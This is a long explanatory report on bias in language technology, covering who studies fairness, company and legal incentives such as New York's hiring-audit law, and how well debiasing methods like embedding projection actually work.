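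Bowman also drew a random sample of ten papers analysing language models that were presented at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. Researchers could have run most of the analyses unchanged on BERT's successors, and the results might have been very different. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model, DeBERTa, reached 96%.

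Other misleading results come from tests made up entirely of examples that a particular model got wrong. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but that model will score zero however rare its mistakes are. Bowman and Dahl (2021) complain that such tests obscure what models can do. An audit for bias has the same limitation if the auditor rewords a prompt until the model produces something offensive. This proves that the model can produce offensive text, which may be important, but reveals little about how often ordinary users will see it.

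Bowman mostly agrees with the critics about bias. None of the case studies concerns a test for social bias, and Bowman writes that language models show serious racial and gender biases, that nobody has a reliable way to reduce them, and that there is no reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. Bowman's concern is that exaggerated claims of failure damage researchers' credibility. A company that can see its filter catching abuse will not believe a researcher who says such filters understand nothing, and it may then ignore the same researcher's accurate evidence that the filter is biased. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

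Bowman attributes much of the problem to well-meant resistance to hype. Readers of an early draft offered a less flattering explanation. They said that authors promoting a new method benefit when existing ones look bad, need an unsolved problem to justify the paper, and often copy citations without checking them. Some of the papers Bowman criticises mention old failures only to introduce a system meant to fix them, which is hard to explain as resistance to hype. Bowman largely agreed, but answered that these motives apply less neatly to papers that only analyse or test models. If that's right, the temptation to exaggerate bias may be strongest among people who publish debiasing methods, because a method looks better when the model scored worse without it.

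Later evidence supports part of Bowman's argument. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the models in papers and the best available was growing by about 4 points a year. They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. But the gap seems to be about the same in papers with negative conclusions as in papers with positive ones. Those with negative conclusions used slightly stronger models, by an estimated 0.29 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They should have used weaker models if researchers were trying to make AI look bad, so this counts against deliberate exaggeration, though not against carelessness.

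Testing an old model doesn't necessarily exaggerate bias either. As *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out, a model's age alone doesn't make a finding obsolete. The newer filters that Chance and Chang audited, for instance, had much the same fault as the old ones. A result from an old model is a reason to test the new one, where the bias may be smaller, larger or much the same.

### Who does the work and who gets the credit

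The incentives described so far could affect any researcher, but fairness research does not attract the same people as the rest of NLP. Tint (2025), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, searched the ACL Anthology for 15 keywords and recorded the gender and location of the top 50 authors for each. Three keywords were "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and the other twelve were topics such as "machine translation" and "speech recognition".

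| | Authors | Women | North America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness keywords | 150 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 39.3% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Other keywords | 600 | 17.8% | 40.3% | 33.0% | 26.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Women were almost twice as common among the fairness authors, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But women made up 40% of authors under "question answering", the same share as under "bias" and more than under "fairness" or "ethics". Each keyword had only 50 authors, so these percentages could easily be off by ten points. Authors at Asian institutions were much rarer in fairness research than elsewhere. Tint took gender from the pronouns in people's profiles and collected no data on race, a serious gap given how much of the research concerns race.

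Tint suggests several causes for these numbers, all speculative. People whom the field has treated badly may choose to study unfairness, students may follow role models, and fairness groups may be more welcoming. Company funding and a lack of data in some languages may also play a part. The author counts can't show which of these explanations are right.

The division of labour could make research reactive. Women were 12% of the leading authors in machine translation and 8% in speech recognition. If the people most concerned about fairness mainly work outside the groups that build such systems, they will usually encounter a system after it is finished, when they can test it but not redesign it. This is a reasonable guess, but Tint's data show only what authors are known for, not who helped decide what to build.

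Not everyone gets the same credit for finding bias, either. Field and colleagues cite Rankin and Thomas (2019), who wrote that when Black women study how race, gender and class interact, colleagues see them as "doing service", but see white academics who do the same research as cutting-edge. Service usually counts for little in hiring and promotion. If Rankin and Thomas are right, the people with the most direct knowledge of a harm may be rewarded least for studying it. Their evidence comes from human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, and Field and colleagues say they used it because they found no published work on the question in NLP. Researchers could test the claim fairly easily by showing hiring committees identical publication lists under different names.

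Few people from the affected groups are in a position to earn academic rewards for finding bias. Field and colleagues report that Black students earned fewer than 4% of the computer science doctorates that American universities awarded to citizens and permanent residents. At five major NLP conferences in 2018, 1,114 of the 2,695 affiliations authors listed were in North America and five were in Africa.

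Research on bias is almost as concentrated. In Shrestha and colleagues' sample of 692 papers, 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The share was 58.3% for papers on general fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and methods that other researchers use. The 52 countries in the sample had a Gini index of 0.78, where 0 means every country produces the same number of papers and 1 means a single country produces them all. That figure leaves out countries with no papers, so the true imbalance could be greater. But Shrestha and colleagues relied mainly on English-language databases that cover richer countries best, which exaggerates the American share by an unknown amount.

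The geographic concentration of research affects which biases researchers find more than whether they find or fix them. An American researcher can download a list of names and test a model for bias against Black Americans in an afternoon. The list is much less useful elsewhere because naming customs differ, and Field and colleagues note that some people studying other languages left out racial bias for this reason. Shrestha and colleagues say that their earlier work in Nepal found forms of bias that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture. The ease of detecting bias is therefore partly a local advantage, and someone who wants to study caste or a regional dialect may have to build the test first.

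Field and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the shortage of proactive research. They borrow the idea of interest convergence from the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued in 1980 that people in power act against racism only when doing so also serves their own interests. They suggest that interest convergence can encourage research on "incremental and surface-level biases" and discourage research that is controversial or would force the field to change. A researcher who reduces a filter's mistakes on AAE posts helps both the filter's owner and the people it wrongly flags, but one who concludes that nobody should build the filter doesn't help the owner.

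Interest convergence fits the scarcity of papers that question whether to build a system, but that scarcity may also exist because people who join an engineering field like building things. The examples that Field and colleagues cite are again from human-computer interaction, mostly diversity programmes that improved an institution's image more than they helped anyone. The idea remains a hypothesis for NLP, and it is hard to disprove because almost any successful reform can be described as useful to somebody powerful. A fair test would take equally good proposals, some to repair existing products and others to replace or withdraw them, and compare how often each kind was funded and published.

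## How do companies, funders and laws shape the work?

A university researcher can show that a commercial language model treats a group badly, but usually only the company that owns the model can change it. A few companies train most of the models that people use, and many other organisations, from employers to websites, build products on top of them. Because outsiders usually can't change these models, they would be pushed towards finding harms even if universities rewarded every kind of research equally. Laws could counteract this pressure by making owners design their systems differently, and funders could pay other people to build alternatives. But lawmakers have mostly required tests and notices, and a good deal of American public research money has disappeared since 2025.

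### Access to the models

What researchers can detect or repair depends on how much of a system they can reach.

| Access | What a researcher can find | What a researcher can change |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app | How the finished product answers individual prompts | The wording of the prompt |
| Programming interface (API), which lets a program send text automatically | Differences in errors or scores across thousands of texts | The model's standing instructions, a filter on its output and, for some models, limited further training |
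| Downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How the model represents groups internally, with tests that anyone can repeat on the same version | The model itself, but only in the researcher's own copy |
| Training data and records | Whose writing is missing and how labellers judged it | The data, and a new model trained on it |

Hartmann and colleagues audited moderation services through APIs, so they could measure the errors but had to infer the causes. An API's owner can also withdraw it. Once Perspective closes, outsiders won't be able to repeat their tests on it.

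The UK Government's *LLM Bias*, a 2026 guide for engineering teams, rates the repairs that these levels allow. Rewriting a model's instructions costs almost nothing and reduces bias moderately. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, costs much more and reduces bias more. Training the model with a reward signal that penalises stereotypes costs the most. The guide gives no measurements to support these ratings, so they are only a rough ranking. However, the repairs it rates highest mostly require control of the model's weights.

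Good models with downloadable weights have therefore made a real difference to mitigation. A university team can fine-tune one on text by speakers of African American English (AAE) and publish the result without asking the company that trained the model. The team may not need an enormous dataset, since the guide mentions significant reductions in bias scores from as few as 30,000 examples. But researchers don't always use this access. Chance and Chang tried to repair ShieldGemma, a filter whose weights Google lets anyone download, but they changed only its written policy, which took far fewer resources than changing the weights.

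Downloadable weights have changed less for proactive research. Most companies that release weights keep the training data private, though the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does publish the data for its OLMo models. Without the data, researchers cannot easily tell whether a model handles African American English badly because the training data contained too little of it or because labellers rated it poorly. The company has also decided what the model is for before anyone can download it. If researchers repair a copy, the repair helps only the people who use that copy.

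### What the companies test and what they train

The largest laboratories now publish results from some bias tests of their models. In 2025, the system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI (the reports that accompany a new model) included scores on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. For example, a model might read about an older man and a younger one and be asked which struggled with a phone. If the text doesn't give the answer, the model should answer that there isn't enough information, but a biased model will tend to pick the older man.

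Both companies also published tests of political even-handedness that autumn. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to matching requests from opposite political sides, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. The grading was done by language models, mainly the companies' own, which may share some of the biases being tested.

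These tests address a different problem from most of the research described so far. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still rate a job application lower because it is written in AAE. BBQ is more relevant, but it tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about people in a story. A model can do well on it and still work badly for some of its users.

Testing for bias doesn't reduce it unless someone acts on the result. To make sure someone does, the UK guide recommends that a company set a limit on bias scores in advance and block any release that exceeds it, even if the model has improved in other ways. The 2025 system cards report BBQ scores but don't commit the companies to such a limit.

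Written behaviour specifications affect how companies train their models. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave, including on contested political subjects. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, to produce and grade training examples. The constitution lists the equal and fair treatment of individuals among the values Claude should weigh. In its article on political bias, Anthropic also describes rewarding Claude during training for answers that reveal neither conservative nor liberal leanings.

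A specification comes before the next model, so it is more proactive than a test of a finished model. But a principle as general as fair treatment does not settle how a model should handle a reclaimed slur or an essay in a minority dialect. The company also decides what the specification includes, so the specification is proactive in the stricter sense only if the needs of particular groups shape it.

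Employees who want to give those needs more weight may not have the authority. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 Americans who work with language data and held a discussion with five practitioners. They report persistent tension between commercial aims and commitments to equity. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The findings suggest that some people who work most closely with the data already know about these faults. If so, a company may learn less from another outside test than researchers hope.

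### New York City's required audits

A legislature can make a company repair its model, which outsiders can't do. New York City passed the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and covers software that plays a large enough part in hiring or promotion decisions. Some of this software processes language, for instance to match applicants with vacancies.

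An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

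Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, but the ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. That may discourage some employers from carrying out the audit that Local Law 144 requires. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers who think company lawyers may consider non-compliance "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation".

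For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule the others. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply, but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

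Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit with 30 ratios can easily include one low figure. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, so neither figure is a good guide to hiring software in general.

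Missing information is an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

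Some audits didn't use real applicants. The rules allow artificial test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor gave invented applicants random scores, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats anyone. Auditors may also combine records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

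Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it benefits if employers take the law seriously. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement across the responsible agency's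 work, but not specifically on hiring software.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't require anything of the people who can repair the software. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's model and training data. An employer with a bad result can change the cut-off score, complain to the vendor or stop using the tool, but it can't retrain the model.

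### Are audits just paperwork?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that audits and similar requirements let companies treat accountability as a routine business expense. Companies inspect and document their systems, but no rule limits what those systems may do. Microsoft, Google and other large companies have developed their own auditing methods, and consultancies sell audits. The institute worries that this activity takes attention away from stricter rules and from whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

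ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* says that the company being audited often pays the auditor, who can then choose a measure of fairness that the system will pass. New York's law limits this by prescribing the measure, but auditors still have a lot of freedom over the data. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

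This criticism is convincing for audits that the company pays for and that have no consequences. It is much weaker for audits by journalists and independent researchers, which the AI Now Institute itself credits with building public pressure over harms from AI. It also applies less to regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago, because these inspections compare a company's conduct with a specific legal standard.

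An audit can influence design if developers know in advance what result would be unacceptable. *Fairness Audits as Theater* suggests, for example, requiring a written justification before anyone deploys a system whose false-positive rate is more than 20% higher for one group than for others. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on labelled tweets would fail this test by a wide margin. A developer who knew the rule beforehand would have a reason to collect and label the tweets differently. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though, and developers might concentrate on the groups that auditors test.

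### Laws about design

The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law because it regulates the people who build a system. Article 10 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include most hiring software, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Under strict conditions, providers may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which could reduce the gaps in data that undermine New York's audits.

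Even so, Article 10 applies only once someone has decided to build the system, and it concerns the data more than the purpose. It also covers only certain uses, and a filter for social media posts, like the one that flags AAE, isn't on the Act's high-risk list. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to commission audits, but the AI Now Institute points out that the law's broad standard lets auditors concentrate on the least threatening issues. There is little experience of how companies will respond to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

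Colorado once had a broader duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required both the developers of high-risk systems and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. The word "foreseeable" would have made a company responsible for harms it could have predicted before building anything. But a developer that published and shared the required documents would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone else showed otherwise, so developers could have met much of the duty through paperwork.

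Colorado's AI law never took effect, so nobody will find out what it would have done. Legislators moved its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27. The law had also become a prime target of the Trump administration, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

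The replacement, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), focuses on what happens to individuals. From January 1, 2027, developers must give their customers documents covering a system's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system, and anyone it affects badly can ask for an explanation, correction of factual errors and human review. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the right to correction doesn't extend to predictions or scores. Someone whose application scored badly because of their dialect could ask a person to reconsider it, but the software could keep giving low scores to other applicants who use that dialect.

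The new law may still give developers some reason to improve their systems, because it sets out how developers and users share the blame in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. But it gives individuals no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must allow companies 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complains that many of the organisations most likely to use these systems are exempt. Business groups think the law requires too much, too soon. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to wait at least a year after publishing the final rules. A legal challenge by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by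 Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, contain a more promising incentive. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to judge whether someone can do a job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers can therefore avoid the cost of providing opt-outs or appeals by choosing a fairer tool, which gives vendors a reason to build one. Whether this works will depend on how much evidence of fairness the state demands. The rules cover only tools that replace human judgement almost entirely, so an employer could avoid them by having a person seriously review each decision.

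### Corporate money

Companies pay for some of the research that is supposed to hold them accountable. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that this money steers researchers even if nobody falsifies a result. They compare it with funding from the tobacco industry, which paid for research on questions such as the role of heredity in cancer. The industry's lawyers then used the findings to suggest that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. A technology company could similarly fund careful work on debiasing but not studies of whether its product should exist.

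Their main example is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded the university team and limited the audit to criteria it supplied. Four of the eight authors worked at Pymetrics, including its chief executive. In exchange, the researchers could examine source code and design details that companies normally keep secret. Otherwise, they would probably have had to test the product from outside, with much less information.

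The best evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine, where reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded studies are more likely to favour the company's product. Young and colleagues have no comparable figures for fairness research. They cite a finding that a large majority of AI ethics researchers at leading American computer science departments had received money from large technology companies, but that finding doesn't show how the money affected their research.

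Direct corporate funding also seems to be less common in some parts of NLP. *Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 204 papers on language technology for education and found that 80 acknowledged government bodies and 20 acknowledged companies. Few discussed possible conflicts of interest. Of the 204 papers, 86 were on essay scoring and grammar correction, which have obvious value to testing companies. That could be a sign of commercial influence, but both tasks have well-known public datasets, and researchers without company funding have good reasons to choose them.

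Many fixes, however, have to be made in industry. A company can put a repair into a product that millions of people already use, whereas only 9.8% of those education papers reported using a system with real users. Companies have also supplied tools to everyone else, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. In 2021, Twitter stopped using an algorithm for cropping pictures after finding it biased, a decision that no university could have made. But companies' owners can stop paying for this work at any time. The AI Now Institute records that Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and that Microsoft laid off an AI ethics team in 2023.

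As the idea of interest convergence would suggest, a company gains from research that helps repair a product it wants to keep selling, but not from research that might conclude it should sell something else. If corporate money influences the research, it should therefore mainly influence which questions researchers study. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish the funding proposals they reject.

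### Public money in the United States

Public funding could pay for research on questions that companies avoid, but in the United States it has become less dependable. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, announced that it would end grants that no longer matched its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, and a federal judge later ordered the government to restore some of those held by University of California researchers. The cancelled grants covered many subjects, and it is unclear how many concerned bias in language technology.

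The federal government has also changed what it means by bias. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risks. An executive order the same month limited federal agencies to buying language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Within four months, OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political even-handedness. They may have had other reasons, since users of every political persuasion complain about slanted answers, but companies that want federal contracts now have a clearer incentive to measure political bias than how well their models understand AAE.

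Unstable funding is likely to harm proactive research more than detection, because a researcher who loses a grant can still afford to test a finished model. A project that pays community members over several years can't easily continue without money, and if it ends, those members may be reluctant to join another. Foundations and governments elsewhere could replace some of the support. Companies could too, but they would be most likely to fund projects that suit their products.

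## How well does removing bias from finished models work?

Debiasing a finished model usually improves its score on the measure the researchers chose. It removes the same bias much less reliably from the rest of the model, or from the products people build with it. This was true of the best-known early method, from 2016, and tests on newer models have mostly found the same, although some methods work well for a narrow purpose.

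### Where the methods act

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), sorts debiasing methods by the stage at which they intervene. Some change what goes into the model, some change its training, and others change how it produces an answer or edit the answer afterwards. Methods that alter the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that stand for words and sentences inside it, are also worth considering separately.

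| Where the method acts | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Counterfactual data augmentation | Swaps words such as "he" and "she" in a collection of text, then trains the model further on the result |
| Training | Human feedback | Rewards the model for the kind of answers that people prefer |
| Internal representations | Projection | Removes the part of each representation that points in a direction associated with gender or race |
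| Outputs or prompts | Self-Debias | Asks the model for discriminatory text, notes which words become more likely, and makes them less likely in the real answer |

Developers can also balance the data before they train a model at all, but then they are no longer repairing a finished one.

### Removing a gender direction

The early method worked on word embeddings, in which each word is a vector (a list of numbers) and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Subtracting one vector from another can capture a relationship. The difference between "man" and "woman", for instance, is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". In an embedding trained on Google News articles, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that it was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker", which gave their paper its title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman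 is to Homemaker?*

To estimate a gender direction, they first took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and found the single direction that accounted for most of these differences. Call this direction g, with a length of one. They then took words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and removed the part of each word's vector that lay along g. If w is the vector of a neutral word, also with a length of one, the dot product w·g measures how far w points along g, and the new vector is w − (w·g)g, rescaled to a length of one.

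Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0). Then w·g = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6g, which is (0.6, 0), from w leaves (0, 0.8). Dividing this by its length, 0.8, gives (0, 1). The new vector has no component along g, so by this definition the word has no gender bias left.

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. A further step makes every neutral word equally close to both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". This can remove useful distinctions, such as the sense of "grandfather" in "grandfathering a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a gentler version.

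The method removes the bias it was designed to remove, and it also removed some less direct bias. Before the repair, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" as opposed to "football", largely because of their female associations. Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" had replaced them in the top five, though "bookkeeper" remained.

### The gender information that stayed

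The two-number example also shows how the method can fail. Suppose a second word, with a male association, starts at (−0.6, −0.8). The same calculation moves it to (0, −1). Neither word now has a component along g, but a program can still tell them apart by the second number. If the second word had started at (−0.6, 0.8), it would have ended at (0, 1), the same point as the first word, and a program could not tell them apart. Whether the repair works therefore depends on how much the other numbers also reflect gender stereotypes, and each word in the Google News embedding has 300 numbers.

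Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that word vectors still reflect gender stereotypes a great deal after being repaired to remove bias. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with women and the 500 most strongly associated with men before the repair, and used a program to sort the repaired vectors into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on the repaired vectors of 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original association of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

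| Share of words assigned to the right gender | Google News embedding, before repair | After repair | Ordinary GloVe embedding | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Trained classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worried that a CV-screening program could learn to favour men from such groupings, even without being given applicants' gender.

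Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a new embedding, using a method called GloVe, instead of repairing a finished one. They tried to push most of the gender information into a single number that users could then delete. The last column of the table shows that the classifier could recover gender from their vectors even more easily than from the repaired ones. Acting during training still seems like the better approach, and Gonen and Goldberg thought so too, but Zhao and colleagues relied on much the same definition of bias.

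These tests are hard to pass. Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, and "nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even in a world without sexism because both jobs involve looking after people. Information that a classifier can recover also does no harm unless an application uses it. The tests are good evidence that the repair left most of the stereotype in place, but they don't show how much discrimination would result.

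Chatbots don't use fixed embeddings of this kind, but the general finding seems to apply to them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an experiment by Himelstein and colleagues (2026) on ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Strongly biased preferences about demographic groups were still distinguishable in the models' internal layers before any output appeared. Safety training had suppressed the preferences in the answers without removing them from those layers.

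### Better scores and weaker models

A lower bias score can also mean that the model has become worse at language. StereoSet, a common bias measure, gives a model a sentence such as "our housekeeper is ___" and records how often it prefers a stereotyped ending to an anti-stereotyped one. The ideal score is 50%, but a useless model that picks endings at random would also average 50%.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on four models, including BERT and GPT-2. On GPT-2, a projection method called SentenceDebias reduced the StereoSet gender bias score the most, from 62.65% to 56.05%. But it also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 30.2 to 65.5. Self-Debias raised perplexity only to 31.9, but it reduced the gender score only to 60.84%.

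The methods were also less consistent on race and religion than on gender. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar measure where 50% is ideal, INLP, another projection method, moved BERT's gender score from 57.25% to 51.15% but its race score from 62.33% to 67.96%. On religion, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2 from 62.86% to 35.24%, so its scores went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their opposites. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion.

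Meade and colleagues found that debiasing did little damage to models' performance on other language tasks once the models had been trained for those tasks. They suggest that this extra training lets a model relearn the information it needs, in which case it can presumably relearn stereotypes too.

BERT and GPT-2 are old, and more recent evidence comes from narrower tests. Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall and thought that methods using a model's own knowledge were promising. One of the more encouraging recent results supports that view. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Adding unbiased reasoning steps to the prompt made all five models' answers less biased, but just asking the models to think step by step made some less biased and others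 more biased.

This is a real success, and it doesn't require access to a model's weights. But the correct answer to many BBQ questions is that there isn't enough information, so reasoning that includes this fact nearly gives the model the answer. Somebody also has to supply the unbiased reasoning, which is much harder in a long conversation than in a multiple-choice test.

The evidence is more discouraging for filters that flag posts in African American English (AAE). Abdullah and Orji cite Halevy and colleagues (2021), who found that standard debiasing methods did not remove the gap between AAE and equivalent mainstream English.

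### Fairness, accuracy and who pays

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up for fairness. INLP, for instance, removes one gender direction, looks for another, and repeats. Each round removes more information about gender and possibly more that the model needs. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) point out in *Fair Enough* that researchers choose the stopping point in different ways, so two teams can report quite different results for the same method. They recommend comparing methods across the whole range of settings, plotting fairness against accuracy and measuring the area under the curve.

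Which program appears less biased depends on how researchers reduce many gaps to one number. Suppose a program that sorts people's biographies by profession has a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women in each of three professions, and a second program has gaps of 0, 0 and 12. The second has the smaller average gap (4 points compared with 5), but the first has the smaller maximum gap (5 compared with 12), so someone promoting either program could truthfully call it fairer.

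Biased test labels can also make a fairer filter look less accurate than it is, so part of the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy may not be real. Where the labels are sound, it matters which group loses accuracy. If a filter wrongly flags harmless AAE tweets five times as often as harmless white-aligned ones, its developer could close the gap by making it wrongly flag both at the higher rate, without helping anyone.

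Debiasing can narrow gaps by harming the best-off group without helping the worst-off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Maheshwari and colleagues that found this in language and image tasks. Its own experiments, on tables of records about things like income and credit, had a different result. Depending on the method, the share of people in disadvantaged groups who received a favourable decision rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the share in advantaged groups fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. This at least transferred favourable decisions between groups rather than only taking them away. Some transfer is unavoidable when the number of favourable decisions is fixed, such as when there are only ten jobs to give out.

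Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged groups. Those groups still benefited, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone. This is promising for data in tables, where a column records each person's sex or race. A text filter usually has no such column, and an employer that uses a different procedure for each race could have legal problems.

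### Bias inside the model and bias in its use

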